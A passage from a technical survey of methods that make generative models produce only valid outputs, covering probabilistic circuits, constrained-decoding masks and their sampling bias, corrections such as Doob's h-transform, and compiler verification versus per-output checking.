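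### The formula "A or B"

Suppose the valid objects are the three combinations of A and B in which at least one is true. The circuit has one branch in which A is true and B can be either true or false, and another in which A is false and B must be true. Let p be the weight of the first branch and q the probability that B is true within it.

| A | B | First branch | Second branch | Probability | With p = 0.6, q = 0.3 |
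|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | p × 1 × q | (1 − p) × 0 × 1 | pq | 0.18 |
| true | false | p × 1 × (1 − q) | (1 − p) × 0 × 0 | p(1 − q) | 0.42 |
| false | true | p × 0 × q | (1 − p) × 1 × 1 | 1 − p | 0.40 |
| false | false | p × 0 × (1 − q) | (1 − p) × 1 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero for every p and q, so the model can't produce (false, false) however badly it is trained. Suitable values of p and q still give any distribution over the three valid combinations. A program can draw a sample without ever retrying by picking a branch and then, if it picked the first, a value for B.

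To find the probability of A given B, the program sets the leaves for A to 1, which gives P(B) = 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.58. P(A and B) is 0.18, so P(A given B) = 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. Learning that B is true lowers the probability of A from 0.6 because B is always true when A is false but only 30% of the time when A is true.

A circuit with the branches "A true, B free" and "B true, A free" would also exclude (false, false). But (true, true) belongs to both branches, so a program that used it to count valid combinations would get four instead of three. Dang and Ermon's automaton for database queries had the same problem.

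### Turning a formula into a circuit

*Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Kisa, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2014) introduced circuits of this kind for any formula about true-or-false variables. To build a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a program splits the variables into two groups. It puts each possible combination of values for the first group into exactly one case, then works out what the formula still requires of the second group in each case. It repeats this within each group until only single variables are left.

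In their example, students choose from four courses: Logic, Knowledge Representation (KR), Probability and Artificial Intelligence (AI). Everyone must take Probability or Logic, AI requires Probability, and KR requires AI or Logic. These rules allow nine of the 16 combinations. The first split separates Logic and KR from the other two courses:

| Case | What the rules still require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
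| KR without Logic | Both Probability and AI | 0.1 |
| Logic, with or without KR | No AI without Probability | 0.3 |
| Neither | Probability | 0.6 |

The weights of the three cases come from the records of 100 students, of whom 10, 30 and 60 fell into the respective cases. The other weights also come from counting. Kisa and colleagues prove that if every possible case has a positive weight, a PSDD gives positive probability to exactly the combinations that satisfy the formula.

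None of the 100 students took Logic, Probability and AI without KR, although the rules allow this combination. The PSDD gives it a probability of 0.6% and gives the seven forbidden combinations exactly zero. The records alone don't show which missing combinations are forbidden and which are just rare.

The structure also adds assumptions that aren't in the rules. Among students who take Logic, this PSDD treats the choices of KR and Probability as independent, and gives each student a 40% chance of taking Probability. In the records, 11 of the 24 Logic students who took KR also took Probability, compared with one of the six who didn't take KR. A PSDD with more cases could capture this difference. Kisa and colleagues prove that for any distribution over such variables, there is a PSDD that can represent it, but that PSDD may have to be much larger.

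### Circuits at the end of a neural network

The weights of this PSDD are the same each time it is used. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) makes the weights depend on an input. A neural network takes the input, such as a picture of a map, and outputs the weights of a circuit that gives the distribution over answers. The formula fixes the circuit's structure, so the network cannot change which answers are possible.

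Their other design uses two circuits. One gives an unrestricted distribution q(y | x) over answers y to the input x. The other, c(x, y), is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. The layer multiplies them and rescales the result:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total probability that q assigns to valid answers. If q makes A and B true independently with probability 0.5, each combination has probability 0.25. The formula "A or B" excludes the combination where both are false, so Z is 0.75 and the other three each get probability 1/3. If both circuits split their variables in the same way, a program can compute Z in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

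Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with a network that predicts each part of the answer independently, and with one trained using a penalty for invalid answers. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a small grid, predicting how people would rank types of sushi, and finding the path with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft II.

| Task | Independent: valid | Independent: exactly right | Penalty: valid | Penalty: exactly right | Semantic layer: valid | Semantic layer: exactly right |
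|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% | 5.6% | 75.2% | 28.5% | 100% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 1.0% | 69.8% | 15.0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft path | 56.9% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 59.4% | 100% | 78.2% |

On the Warcraft maps, 43% of the independent network's paths were invalid, and nearly all the valid ones were correct. The semantic layer made every path valid and raised the share of correct paths by 23 points, so it did more than replace invalid paths with arbitrary valid ones.

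*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to continuous values. Its layer, PAL, enforces combinations of linear inequalities, which can describe a region with holes or several separate parts. Z is now an integral, and PAL uses polynomials for the density because a program can integrate them exactly over regions with flat sides. PAL divides the region into simple shapes (triangles in two dimensions) and integrates each term of the polynomial only once, before training, because each new input changes only the coefficients.

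PAL was tested on predicting where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus would go next, with the areas they couldn't enter marked by hand. PAL gave these areas zero probability, while a network that output a mixture of bell curves gave them 14% to 21% and fitted the actual movements less well. But a position on a map has only two coordinates, and PAL's integrals become much harder with more dimensions or a more complicated region.

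More recent tests also show the limits of the original layer. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gave each method five seconds per training example. The semantic layer ran out of time on Warcraft maps of 12×12 and 30×30 squares, and on sums of 16 or more handwritten digits. It had handled 12×12 maps in 2022, so the result probably depends on the time limit and on how the path rules were written as a formula.

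Their own method, CASPER, found valid paths on all the 30×30 maps and the lowest-weight path on 12.1% of them, compared with 5.1% for the network alone. It sets the variables in a fixed order, giving each the most probable value still allowed. Extra rules, derived in advance, ensure that later variables always have a valid value left. CASPER is therefore more like a sound mask than a probabilistic circuit. It guarantees one valid answer but doesn't provide a distribution over all valid answers from which to compute something like P(A given B).

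### CircuitSynth: a valid plan and a written text

*CircuitSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) produces synthetic training data, using a PSDD to decide what each text should contain and a language model to write it. (An unrelated 2024 system for designing electronic circuits has the same name.) Each text starts as a plan, a list of true-or-false attributes such as "the subject is a person" and "the relation is place of birth". A formula defines which attributes can go together. For example, a person can't have a manufacturer.

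A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, generates example plans with matching texts, and a checker discards any plan that breaks the formula. The PSDD learns its weights from the remaining plans, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns to turn plans into text. An optimization step then adjusts the PSDD's weights so that rare attributes appear as often as the user wants, while keeping the distribution as close as possible to the learned one. The adjustment can't make the PSDD produce invalid plans because it changes only the weights. To generate a text, the system samples a plan, and the smaller model writes the text from it while a mask allows only tokens compatible with the plan's values.

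Their theorem states that for any positive weights, every plan the PSDD samples satisfies the formula. It doesn't cover the text. Cheng and colleagues divide the probability of an invalid text into two parts:

P(invalid text) = P(invalid plan) + P(invalid text, given a valid plan)

The theorem makes the first part zero. The second part depends on the language model and the mask. Cheng and colleagues argue that it approaches zero if the mask's automaton represents the plan accurately, but this is hard for free text. For example, if Ada is Ben's teacher in the plan, the sentence "Ben taught Ada" contains the right names but reverses their roles.

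The system was tested on WebNLG, a collection of facts with matching descriptions, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. TreeSynth, the strongest of the earlier methods, divides the space of possible texts into a tree of categories.

| Method | WebNLG: valid | WebNLG: facts matching the plan | WebNLG: rare combinations covered | ZebraLogic: valid | ZebraLogic: facts matching the plan | ZebraLogic: rare combinations covered |
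|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 82% | 15.2% | 12.4% | 55% | 2.1% |
| TreeSynth | 96.8% | 91% | 35.2% | 81.2% | 78% | 18.5% |
| CircuitSynth without the formula | 88.4% | 86% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 68% | 21.5% |
| PSDD without the large model's examples | 100% | 93% | 10.5% | 100% | 92% | 6.8% |
| CircuitSynth | 100% | 99% | 52.1% | 100% | 98% | 42.5% |

Without the large model's examples, the PSDD's outputs were always valid but covered few rare combinations. As in the random-weights test of ARCS, the structure ensured validity, but the model had to learn everything else. In a separate comparison, adding the formula and the optimization step raised the time per sample only from 38 to 42 milliseconds.

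Even with the full system, 1% to 2% of the facts in the texts didn't match the plan. This figure is approximate because the published breakdown shows a perfect match at every ZebraLogic difficulty level, while the overall result is 98%. A match also shows only that the text agrees with the plan, which can satisfy every rule and still give someone the wrong birthplace.

### How large the circuit can get

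The circuit for "A or B" is tiny, but some formulas need enormous ones. *CircuitSynth* gives an upper bound on circuit size on the order of N · 2^w, where N is the number of variables and w is the treewidth, a measure of how interconnected the variables are. The treewidth is 1 if the links between variables form a tree, and N − 1 if every variable is linked to every other. For 200 variables, the bound is about 3,200 at a treewidth of 4 and 220 trillion at a treewidth of 40. Cheng and colleagues found treewidths of at most 4 in their data, and their circuit for WebNLG has about 150,000 parameters. For the Warcraft maps, Ahmed and colleagues report a constraint circuit of size 10^10.

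Better compilers can't remove this problem entirely. A single pass through a compiled circuit shows whether the formula has a solution. That question is NP-complete, so a compiler that quickly produced a small circuit for every formula would solve a problem that has no known polynomial-time method. CASPER avoids building a probabilistic circuit, but the work of preparing its extra rules can also grow exponentially with the number of linked variables.

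Circuits can still be much smaller than the finite automata that many masks use. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, point to conditions that need an exponentially large automaton but only a moderately sized circuit. The automaton has to branch on one variable at a time, while a circuit like the one for the courses can branch on a statement about several variables at once, such as "KR without Logic".

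### Why circuits trail transformers

Probabilistic circuits model text less well than transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they are limited to sums and products that allow exact answers. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, narrowed the gap by making circuits much larger. They used hidden Markov models, circuits that carry one of h hidden states from each token to the next. Updating the states normally takes h² operations per token. They replaced the full table of weights with two sparse ones, which cut this to about 2h^1.5 and let them increase h from 32,768 to 524,288 on a character-level test.

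On the One Billion Word dataset, this kind of change lowered the perplexity from 321 to 190, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 190 equally likely tokens. A diffusion language model achieved 40 or less. The circuits are very fast, however, taking 0.017 seconds to generate 256 characters in the character-level test. An older diffusion model took 3.6 seconds and fitted the data slightly less well.

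In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to two causes. The first is that a circuit predicts the next token by averaging a limited set of fixed distributions. If none of these gives a particular word a probability above 0.6, no average of them can either, even when the text so far makes the word almost certain. Zhao and colleagues replaced the averaging in a hidden Markov model with a softmax over logits. The modified model performed about as well as a two-layer transformer on a small collection of news text, although a gap remained on a larger collection from Wikipedia. But it is no longer made only of sums and products, so its marginals can no longer be calculated in one pass.

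The second cause is that most circuits combine their variables according to a fixed tree, whereas a transformer can change which words it connects from one sentence to the next. Zhao and colleagues built one dataset in which tokens depended on their neighbours and another in which they depended on distant tokens. They measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The circuit's loss was about 3.15 with a tree that suited the data, close to the transformer's 3.02, but about 6.3 with the tree designed for the other dataset. A PSDD also has a fixed tree, so a tree that keeps the formula's circuit small may suit the data badly.

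A sum node can combine circuits that have different trees. Zhao and colleagues prove that such combinations can represent some functions with far fewer nodes than any single-tree circuit can, but nobody yet knows how to train them well. Combining separately trained circuits lowered the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of the two artificial datasets, but the loss on the news text stayed at 6.53.

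Some researchers therefore use circuits alongside neural networks, for example to estimate how likely a language model is to complete a prefix into a valid text. In the semantic layers, a network outputs the circuit's weights, but *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that predicting all the weights scales poorly to large vocabularies. Its method, CoDD, instead learns one circuit that captures how tokens depend on each other, and multiplies the circuit's distribution by a network's separate predictions for each position.

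## How guaranteed validity changes what the model samples

A mask preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not between those of finished objects. A masked model therefore usually doesn't sample from the original model's distribution conditioned on validity, whereas rejection sampling does. Other guarantees can also change the distribution. For example, models that generated SELFIES matched their training molecules less closely than models that generated SMILES. For a mask, however, we can calculate the change exactly.

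*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of three bits. The model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and a valid string contains exactly one 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely, so the conditional distribution gives each of them 1/3. A masked sampler can start with either bit, so it starts with 1 half the time. After a 1, it has to write two zeros, so 100 has a probability of 1/2. The other two strings get 1/4 each.

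The change can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a valid string has five bits and is either 00000 or any string that starts with 1. There are 17 such strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. The masked sampler starts with 0 half the time and must then complete 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2.

Masking can also override what the model has learned. *Attention Meets Reachability* describes a language with only two valid texts, `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. It stops after `a` 10% of the time and follows `b` with `a` only 1% of the time. Without a mask, 6% of its outputs are `a` and 0.4% are `ba`, so `ba` should make up about 6% of the valid outputs. With the mask, it makes up 40%.

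### The exact correction

Let h(s) be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the partial text s, finishes with a valid object. The chance that it writes the token v next and then finishes validly is p(v | s) × h(sv), where sv is s followed by v. Dividing by the total chance of finishing validly from s gives the correct probability for v:

p(v | s, valid) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

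Mathematicians call this Doob's h-transform. In the three-bit example, h is 3/8 at the start, 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1. The first bit should be 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/8) = 2/3, and 1 with probability 1/3. After a 0, both choices for the second bit have the same h, so they stay equally likely, and every valid string has probability 1/3. In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

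A sound and complete mask depends only on whether h is zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token.

Calculating h means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. A language model's prediction depends on the whole text so far, so each continuation needs its own runs of the network, and there are usually far too many to evaluate. The problem is hard even for very simple models. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) consider a model that picks every token uniformly at random. Its h is the fraction of all continuations that are valid, so anyone who could compute h could also count the strings of a given length that a grammar accepts. For context-free grammars, that counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any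 problem in NP.

There are exceptions. A program can list every object in a small valid set. Dang and Ermon's backward totals for diffusion models are exact values of h, because the network predicts each blank separately.

Nie and colleagues measured how far masking departs from the conditional distribution in cases like these. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On balanced strings of up to 16 brackets, nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.418 for a toy model and 0.996 for the language model Qwen3-8B. The toy model's masked strings averaged 5.85 brackets instead of 2.77. On JSON schemas with 3 to 24 valid outputs, Qwen3-8B's distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

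The 0.996 doesn't necessarily mean that the masked output was bad. Without the mask, Qwen3-8B had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string in this test. The conditional distribution therefore describes what the model does in that rare case, and a user may have no reason to prefer it.

### Feasible mass

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of masking using the feasible mass, the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the allowed next tokens. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the feasible mass at that step, so the probability of a finished string is its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at all its steps.

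| String | Unmasked probability | Feasible mass at each step | Product | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Masking favours 100 because the mask had to intervene twice while the sampler wrote it, and only once for each of the other strings.

Reddy and colleagues call the sum, over all steps, of the logarithm of 1 divided by the feasible mass the "projection tax". Its average over masked outputs equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the masked and unmasked models. This is another measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

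Part of the tax is unavoidable, because any sampler that never produces invalid objects must diverge from the unmasked model. The smallest possible divergence is log(1/p), where p is the unmasked model's probability of producing a valid output. The tax alone therefore doesn't measure how far the output is from the conditional distribution. In the three-bit example, 0.98 of the average tax of 1.04 is unavoidable, while in the five-bit example only 0.63 of 1.39 is.

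A forced token can also have a very low feasible mass without changing the relative probabilities of valid outputs. If every valid output starts with `{`, the mask divides all their probabilities by the same number at that step. Reddy and colleagues argue that forcing such a token still worsens the model's later predictions, because it puts the model in a context it would rarely have produced. If so, the conditional distribution has the same problem, and even an exact h-transform would not solve it.

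### Reweighting several texts at once

Rejection sampling needs no estimate of h, but it would take about ten million attempts per valid string in the Qwen3-8B bracket test. Sequential Monte Carlo makes better use of its samples by building several texts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, it weights each particle and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so some texts are copied and others dropped. With an ordinary mask, the weight is the feasible mass at that step.

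In the three-bit example, about half the particles start with 1. At the second step their feasible mass is 1/2, compared with 1 for the others, so resampling cuts their share from 1/2 to 1/3. The three strings come out equally common with many particles, but the result can still be far off with only a few.

Dang and colleagues reduce the number of particles needed by improving how each token is proposed. Their first change is a mask that accounts for the length limit. For constraints that a finite automaton can express, a program works backwards from the accepting states to find which states can still reach one within the remaining tokens. They tested the mask on 1,000 tasks in which Llama 3.1 8B had to call a function within 128 tokens. For calls in JSON with four particles, outputs satisfied the constraint 95.3% of the time with an ordinary mask and every time with the new one. Most failures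 with the ordinary mask occurred because the output ran out of tokens.

The second change adds an estimate of h, using a hidden Markov model (a type of probabilistic circuit) trained to imitate the language model. A program calculates exactly how likely the hidden Markov model is to finish validly and uses the result to adjust the language model's probabilities. Generating two million samples for the preparation takes about two hours of GPU time, and training takes up to three hours more.

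These are the results on 500 database questions, where a query is correct if it returns the right answer. The times come from the function-calling test.

| Proposal | Time per token, relative to no mask | Correct, 1 particle | Correct, 4 particles | Correct, 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 1.08 | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Mask with length limit | 1.10 | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
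| The same with a small hidden Markov model | 3.11 | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov model made the results worse with one particle, when there is nothing to resample, and hardly changed them with eight. It helped more with function calls in JSON, where 70.5% were right with four particles and a larger hidden Markov model, compared with 69.7% with 16 particles and an ordinary mask. But the larger hidden Markov model makes generating each token ten times slower, so needing fewer particles may not save any time.

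### Look-ahead for constraints with huge automata

Some constraints are easy to state but need an enormous automaton. Suppose at least one of 20 keywords must appear exactly once. A deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, needs about 3^20 states, or 3.5 billion, to record whether each keyword has appeared never, once or more often. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several routes at once, so it can use a separate small branch for each keyword. But a text in which two keywords each appear exactly once then has two routes and is counted twice, the same problem as in Dang and Ermon's automaton for database queries.

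In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) avoid the double counting with a system called NFA-LM. Before generation, it draws random samples of valid endings for each combination of automaton state and hidden state, counting each ending along only one route. During generation, it uses these samples to estimate the hidden Markov model's chance of finishing validly. The error in this estimate was meant to stay within 10%, and the largest error in their tests was about 0.3%. Sun and Meel have no bound on how far the hidden Markov model is from the language model it imitates.

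The experiment compared methods on 500 constraints of this type, using the model Gemma-4-E2B. GPT-5.6 Luna gave each text that met its constraint a grade from 1 to 4. Ctrl-G, an earlier method, calculates the hidden Markov model's probabilities exactly but needs a deterministic automaton.

| Method | Constraint met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar (mask only) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
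| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Only XGrammar and NFA-LM can be compared directly on quality, because the other two scores leave out more than half the constraints. One task required some keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". Under XGrammar's mask, a model wrote a sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit. The mask allowed each repetition because the text could still become valid. With NFA-LM, the model wrote a normal sentence that contained "uses" twice.

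### A correction from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues estimate h without imitating the language model. A masking engine already tracks the parser and lexer states, and both carry information about what can go wrong later. In one of their grammars, for example, the parser still needs an operator after `(bv`, but the lexer state shows that only `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr` remain possible.

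The SHIM system learns from 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar. It labels every step of an output according to whether the finished text was valid, then trains a small model to predict the label from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. In the five-bit example, 1/16 of the texts that start with 0 and all of the texts that start with 1 are valid, so the predictions should be close to 1/16 and 1, the exact values of h.

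SHIM was tested with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short formulas. The comparison includes ASAp, which generates repeatedly and shifts later samples away from dead ends it has already found.

| Method | Average KL divergence from the conditional distribution | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |
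| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 s |

ASAp approaches the conditional distribution as it collects more samples, so its results after 100 samples understate what it can eventually achieve. But it was already the slowest method, and on a full SQL grammar it needed about 84 minutes for a single output. The evidence for SHIM on SQL is limited because Özgü and colleagues tried only four queries. The logistic regression improved on the mask for three of them. SHIM also can't distinguish between two texts in the same parser and lexer state, even if their chances of finishing validly are very different.

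### When the estimates are wrong

Errors in these estimates change the distribution, but every output stays valid as long as the mask stays in place. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that the guarantee holds for any learned adjustment to the logits, provided the mask comes afterwards. Suppose a program swaps the two values of h in the three-bit example, using 1/4 for a first bit of 0 and 1/2 for a first bit of 1. The string 100 then has probability 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. This is worse than masking alone, but every string is still valid.

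NFA-LM has no separate mask and relies on its estimates to exclude dead ends. Sun and Meel show that whenever the hidden Markov model's true chance of finishing validly is zero, the estimate is also zero, however inaccurate the other estimates are. The sampler therefore never chooses a dead end while any token has a positive estimate. But if too many of the random precomputations fail, every estimate can be zero. The analysis then allows any rule for choosing the next token, so validity is no longer certain. Using an ordinary mask in that case would restore the guarantee.

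A good distribution, by contrast, needs accurate estimates. Nie and colleagues prove that if every estimate of h is within δ of the true value, the total variation distance at one step is at most δ/(m − δ), where m is the average h of the masked model's choices. With δ = 0.05 and m = 0.5, the bound is about 0.11. With m = 0.06, it is 5, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1.

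In the bracket test with the toy model, a one-token lookahead estimate that took little compute reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359. The same estimate made the results worse on three JSON schemas. Trying eight random continuations for each candidate token reduced the distance to 0.018, but took about 86 runs of the network per position.

### An impossibility result for speculative decoding

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. The program accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the large model and q is its probability under the small one. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. The output then follows the large model's distribution exactly.

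Nie and colleagues prove that a decoder combining this procedure with a mask samples exactly from the masked distribution. They assume that the decoder uses the constraint only through the set of tokens allowed next, applies the usual acceptance rule to the masked versions of both models, and restores the correct state of the constraint whenever it discards drafted tokens. Such a decoder therefore cannot sample from the conditional distribution when it differs from the masked one. In 33 tests with real language models, the outputs were within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

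Speculative decoding therefore adds no distortion of its own. If the acceptance rule instead uses the large model's probabilities after the h-transform, the output follows the conditional distribution. On small JSON schemas where Nie and colleagues could calculate h, such a decoder came within about 0.005 of that distribution.

### Training under the mask

The methods above leave the language model unchanged and correct its choices during generation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) instead trains the model while the mask is active. For each input, the model samples three outputs, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well it predicts the input. Training, which doesn't need correct answers, then raises the probability of outputs that score better than the rest of their group.

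The second score matters because the first favours generic outputs. Some models trained with only one score did worse than before training. With both, all nine combinations of task and model size improved on ordinary masked generation, by an average of 9.8 points.

The table shows a 1-billion-parameter model's results on two of the tasks, translating English into glosses (the written labels for signs in a sign language) and extracting names from text. F1 combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model found.

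| Method | Generation cost | Glosses (BLEU) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, most probable token | 1× | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Mask, beam search | about 3× | 0.380 | 0.586 |
| Importance sampling, 10 particles | about 10× | 0.302 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | about 10× | 0.236 | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL | 1×, plus training | 0.554 | 0.577 |

Both particle methods correct for the mask's bias, yet on glosses they did worse than simply taking the most probable allowed token. They also used extra scores to rank outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Still, a small model may have poor preferences among valid outputs, and reproducing those preferences faithfully doesn't help. GrammarRL trains the model to change these preferences. The mask still guarantees validity afterwards, but each new grammar requires new training. On the third task, classifying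 scientific abstracts, importance sampling did better than GrammarRL, 0.442 to 0.400.

### Whether constraints help or harm accuracy

Masks clearly help when a model can't follow the format without them. Reddy and colleagues asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to translate English sentences into formal logic, and counted an answer only if it was both valid and right. Instructions and examples alone gave success rates of 1% or less, and a mask raised them to 15–23%. A schema mask also increased the share of exactly correct JSON answers in the earlier test of Llama 3.2 1B.

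The results for mathematics are very different. On MATH500, a set of difficult problems, the same study separated the effect of describing the schema in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model size | Plain prompt | Schema in prompt, no mask | Schema in prompt, mask | Free draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
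| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

In the last column, the model first drafts an answer in any form, then writes the structured answer under the mask with the draft in its context. The final output has the same guarantee, but the model has to generate more text. The two steps can also use different models. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, a 7B model writing the draft and a 1.5B model writing the structured answer reached about 91%, compared with 86% for a masked 14B model working alone.

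Reddy and colleagues blame the losses on low feasible mass, which the draft raises by making the required format more likely. A simpler explanation for at least part of them is that the mask leaves the model no room for working. The schema in their worked example has a single field, for the final answer. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, the masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 after the first step. With a draft, it correctly answered 14. If the schemas in the tests have the same form, the comparison can't separate the effect of masking from that of answering without any working. A schema with a field for working before the answer would test this.

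Sampling bias probably accounts for some errors too. On the database questions, the share of correct queries rose from 59.8% with an ordinary mask and one particle to about 69% with a better mask and eight particles. But drafting raised the 1B model's score on GSM8K from 15% to 39% without correcting the bias directly. On MATH500, the 14B model still scored 17 points lower with a draft and a mask than with a plain prompt, although the draft gave it the same freedom to work through the problem.

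## Proving the generator correct compared with checking each output

A mask is a program, and a bug in it can break the guarantee. Picard's comparison of engines found about 3.4 million tokens that XGrammar wrongly allowed. A developer can either prove once that the masking program is correct, so that nobody has to check its outputs, or leave the generator unproved and run a small checking program on every finished object. Compiler designers have had the same choice for decades, and much of what they learned applies to generators.

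### Two ways to trust a compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into machine code that does something else. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) presents a machine-checked correctness proof for the part of the CompCert compiler that generates the instructions. Leroy calls a compiler verified if a formal proof shows that any code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. A verified compiler may also report an error and produce no code, so a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, just as a generator that always writes the same valid string counts as valid by construction.

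In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct. They objected that even a minor revision to a proven compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to discourage changes to the design. Their method doesn't depend on how the compiler works. After every run, an analyser compares the source program with the output. If it can show that the output is correct, it writes a proof, which a much simpler program then checks. Otherwise, it produces a case in which the two programs behave differently. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000), Necula applied this approach to the GNU C compiler, which had no correctness proof, by comparing the program before and after each stage of compilation.

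Checking each output can give as strong a guarantee as proving the generator correct. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler and a proved validator together make a verified compiler, if the combination reports an error whenever validation fails. A rejection loop with a correct checker gives the same kind of guarantee, with a neural network in place of the compiler. The loop may never output anything, but Leroy's definition doesn't require a verified compiler to produce code either.

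*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) combines the two approaches. The coding agent Claude Code wrote the Axon compiler and its proofs in Lean over 34 days. The two stages that break the source program into simple steps and turn those steps into instructions are straightforward and rarely change, so the agent proved them correct. The optimizations change often, so each one outputs a certificate along with the transformed program. A checker that was itself proved correct examines the certificate, and if the certificate fails, the compiler discards the optimization and keeps the slower but correct code. The agent could therefore add a new rule for assigning values to the processor's registers within minutes, without updating a proof.

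### Answers that come with evidence

Checking is easier when the program supplies evidence for its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return such evidence, called a witness, with every answer. Its first example is deciding whether a graph is bipartite, that is, whether we can colour its nodes red and green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user can't tell whether a bug has affected the answer. A certifying program supports a "yes" with a colouring and a "no" with an odd cycle, which is a closed path with an odd number of edges.

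Suppose the graph contains the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is red, then B must be green, C red, D green and E red, but the last edge joins E to A, which is also red. The checker only has to confirm that the five edges exist and form a closed path. The user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, but doesn't need to know why every graph without a two-colouring contains such a cycle.

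Finding the witness takes little extra work. The program colours the graph outwards from one node and records which neighbour gave each node its colour. If an edge joins two nodes of the same colour, the program follows these records back from both ends until the two paths meet. The two paths and the edge form the odd cycle.

McConnell and colleagues point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that a certifying program can be tested on every input, whereas ordinary tests need inputs with known answers. Mehlhorn adds, in lecture slides with the same title, that a developer can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Similarly, many users of commercial language models can't inspect the weights or the masking engine, but they can check the text they receive. A checker is also usually small enough to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports machine-checked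 proofs for checkers from LEDA, a library of algorithms.

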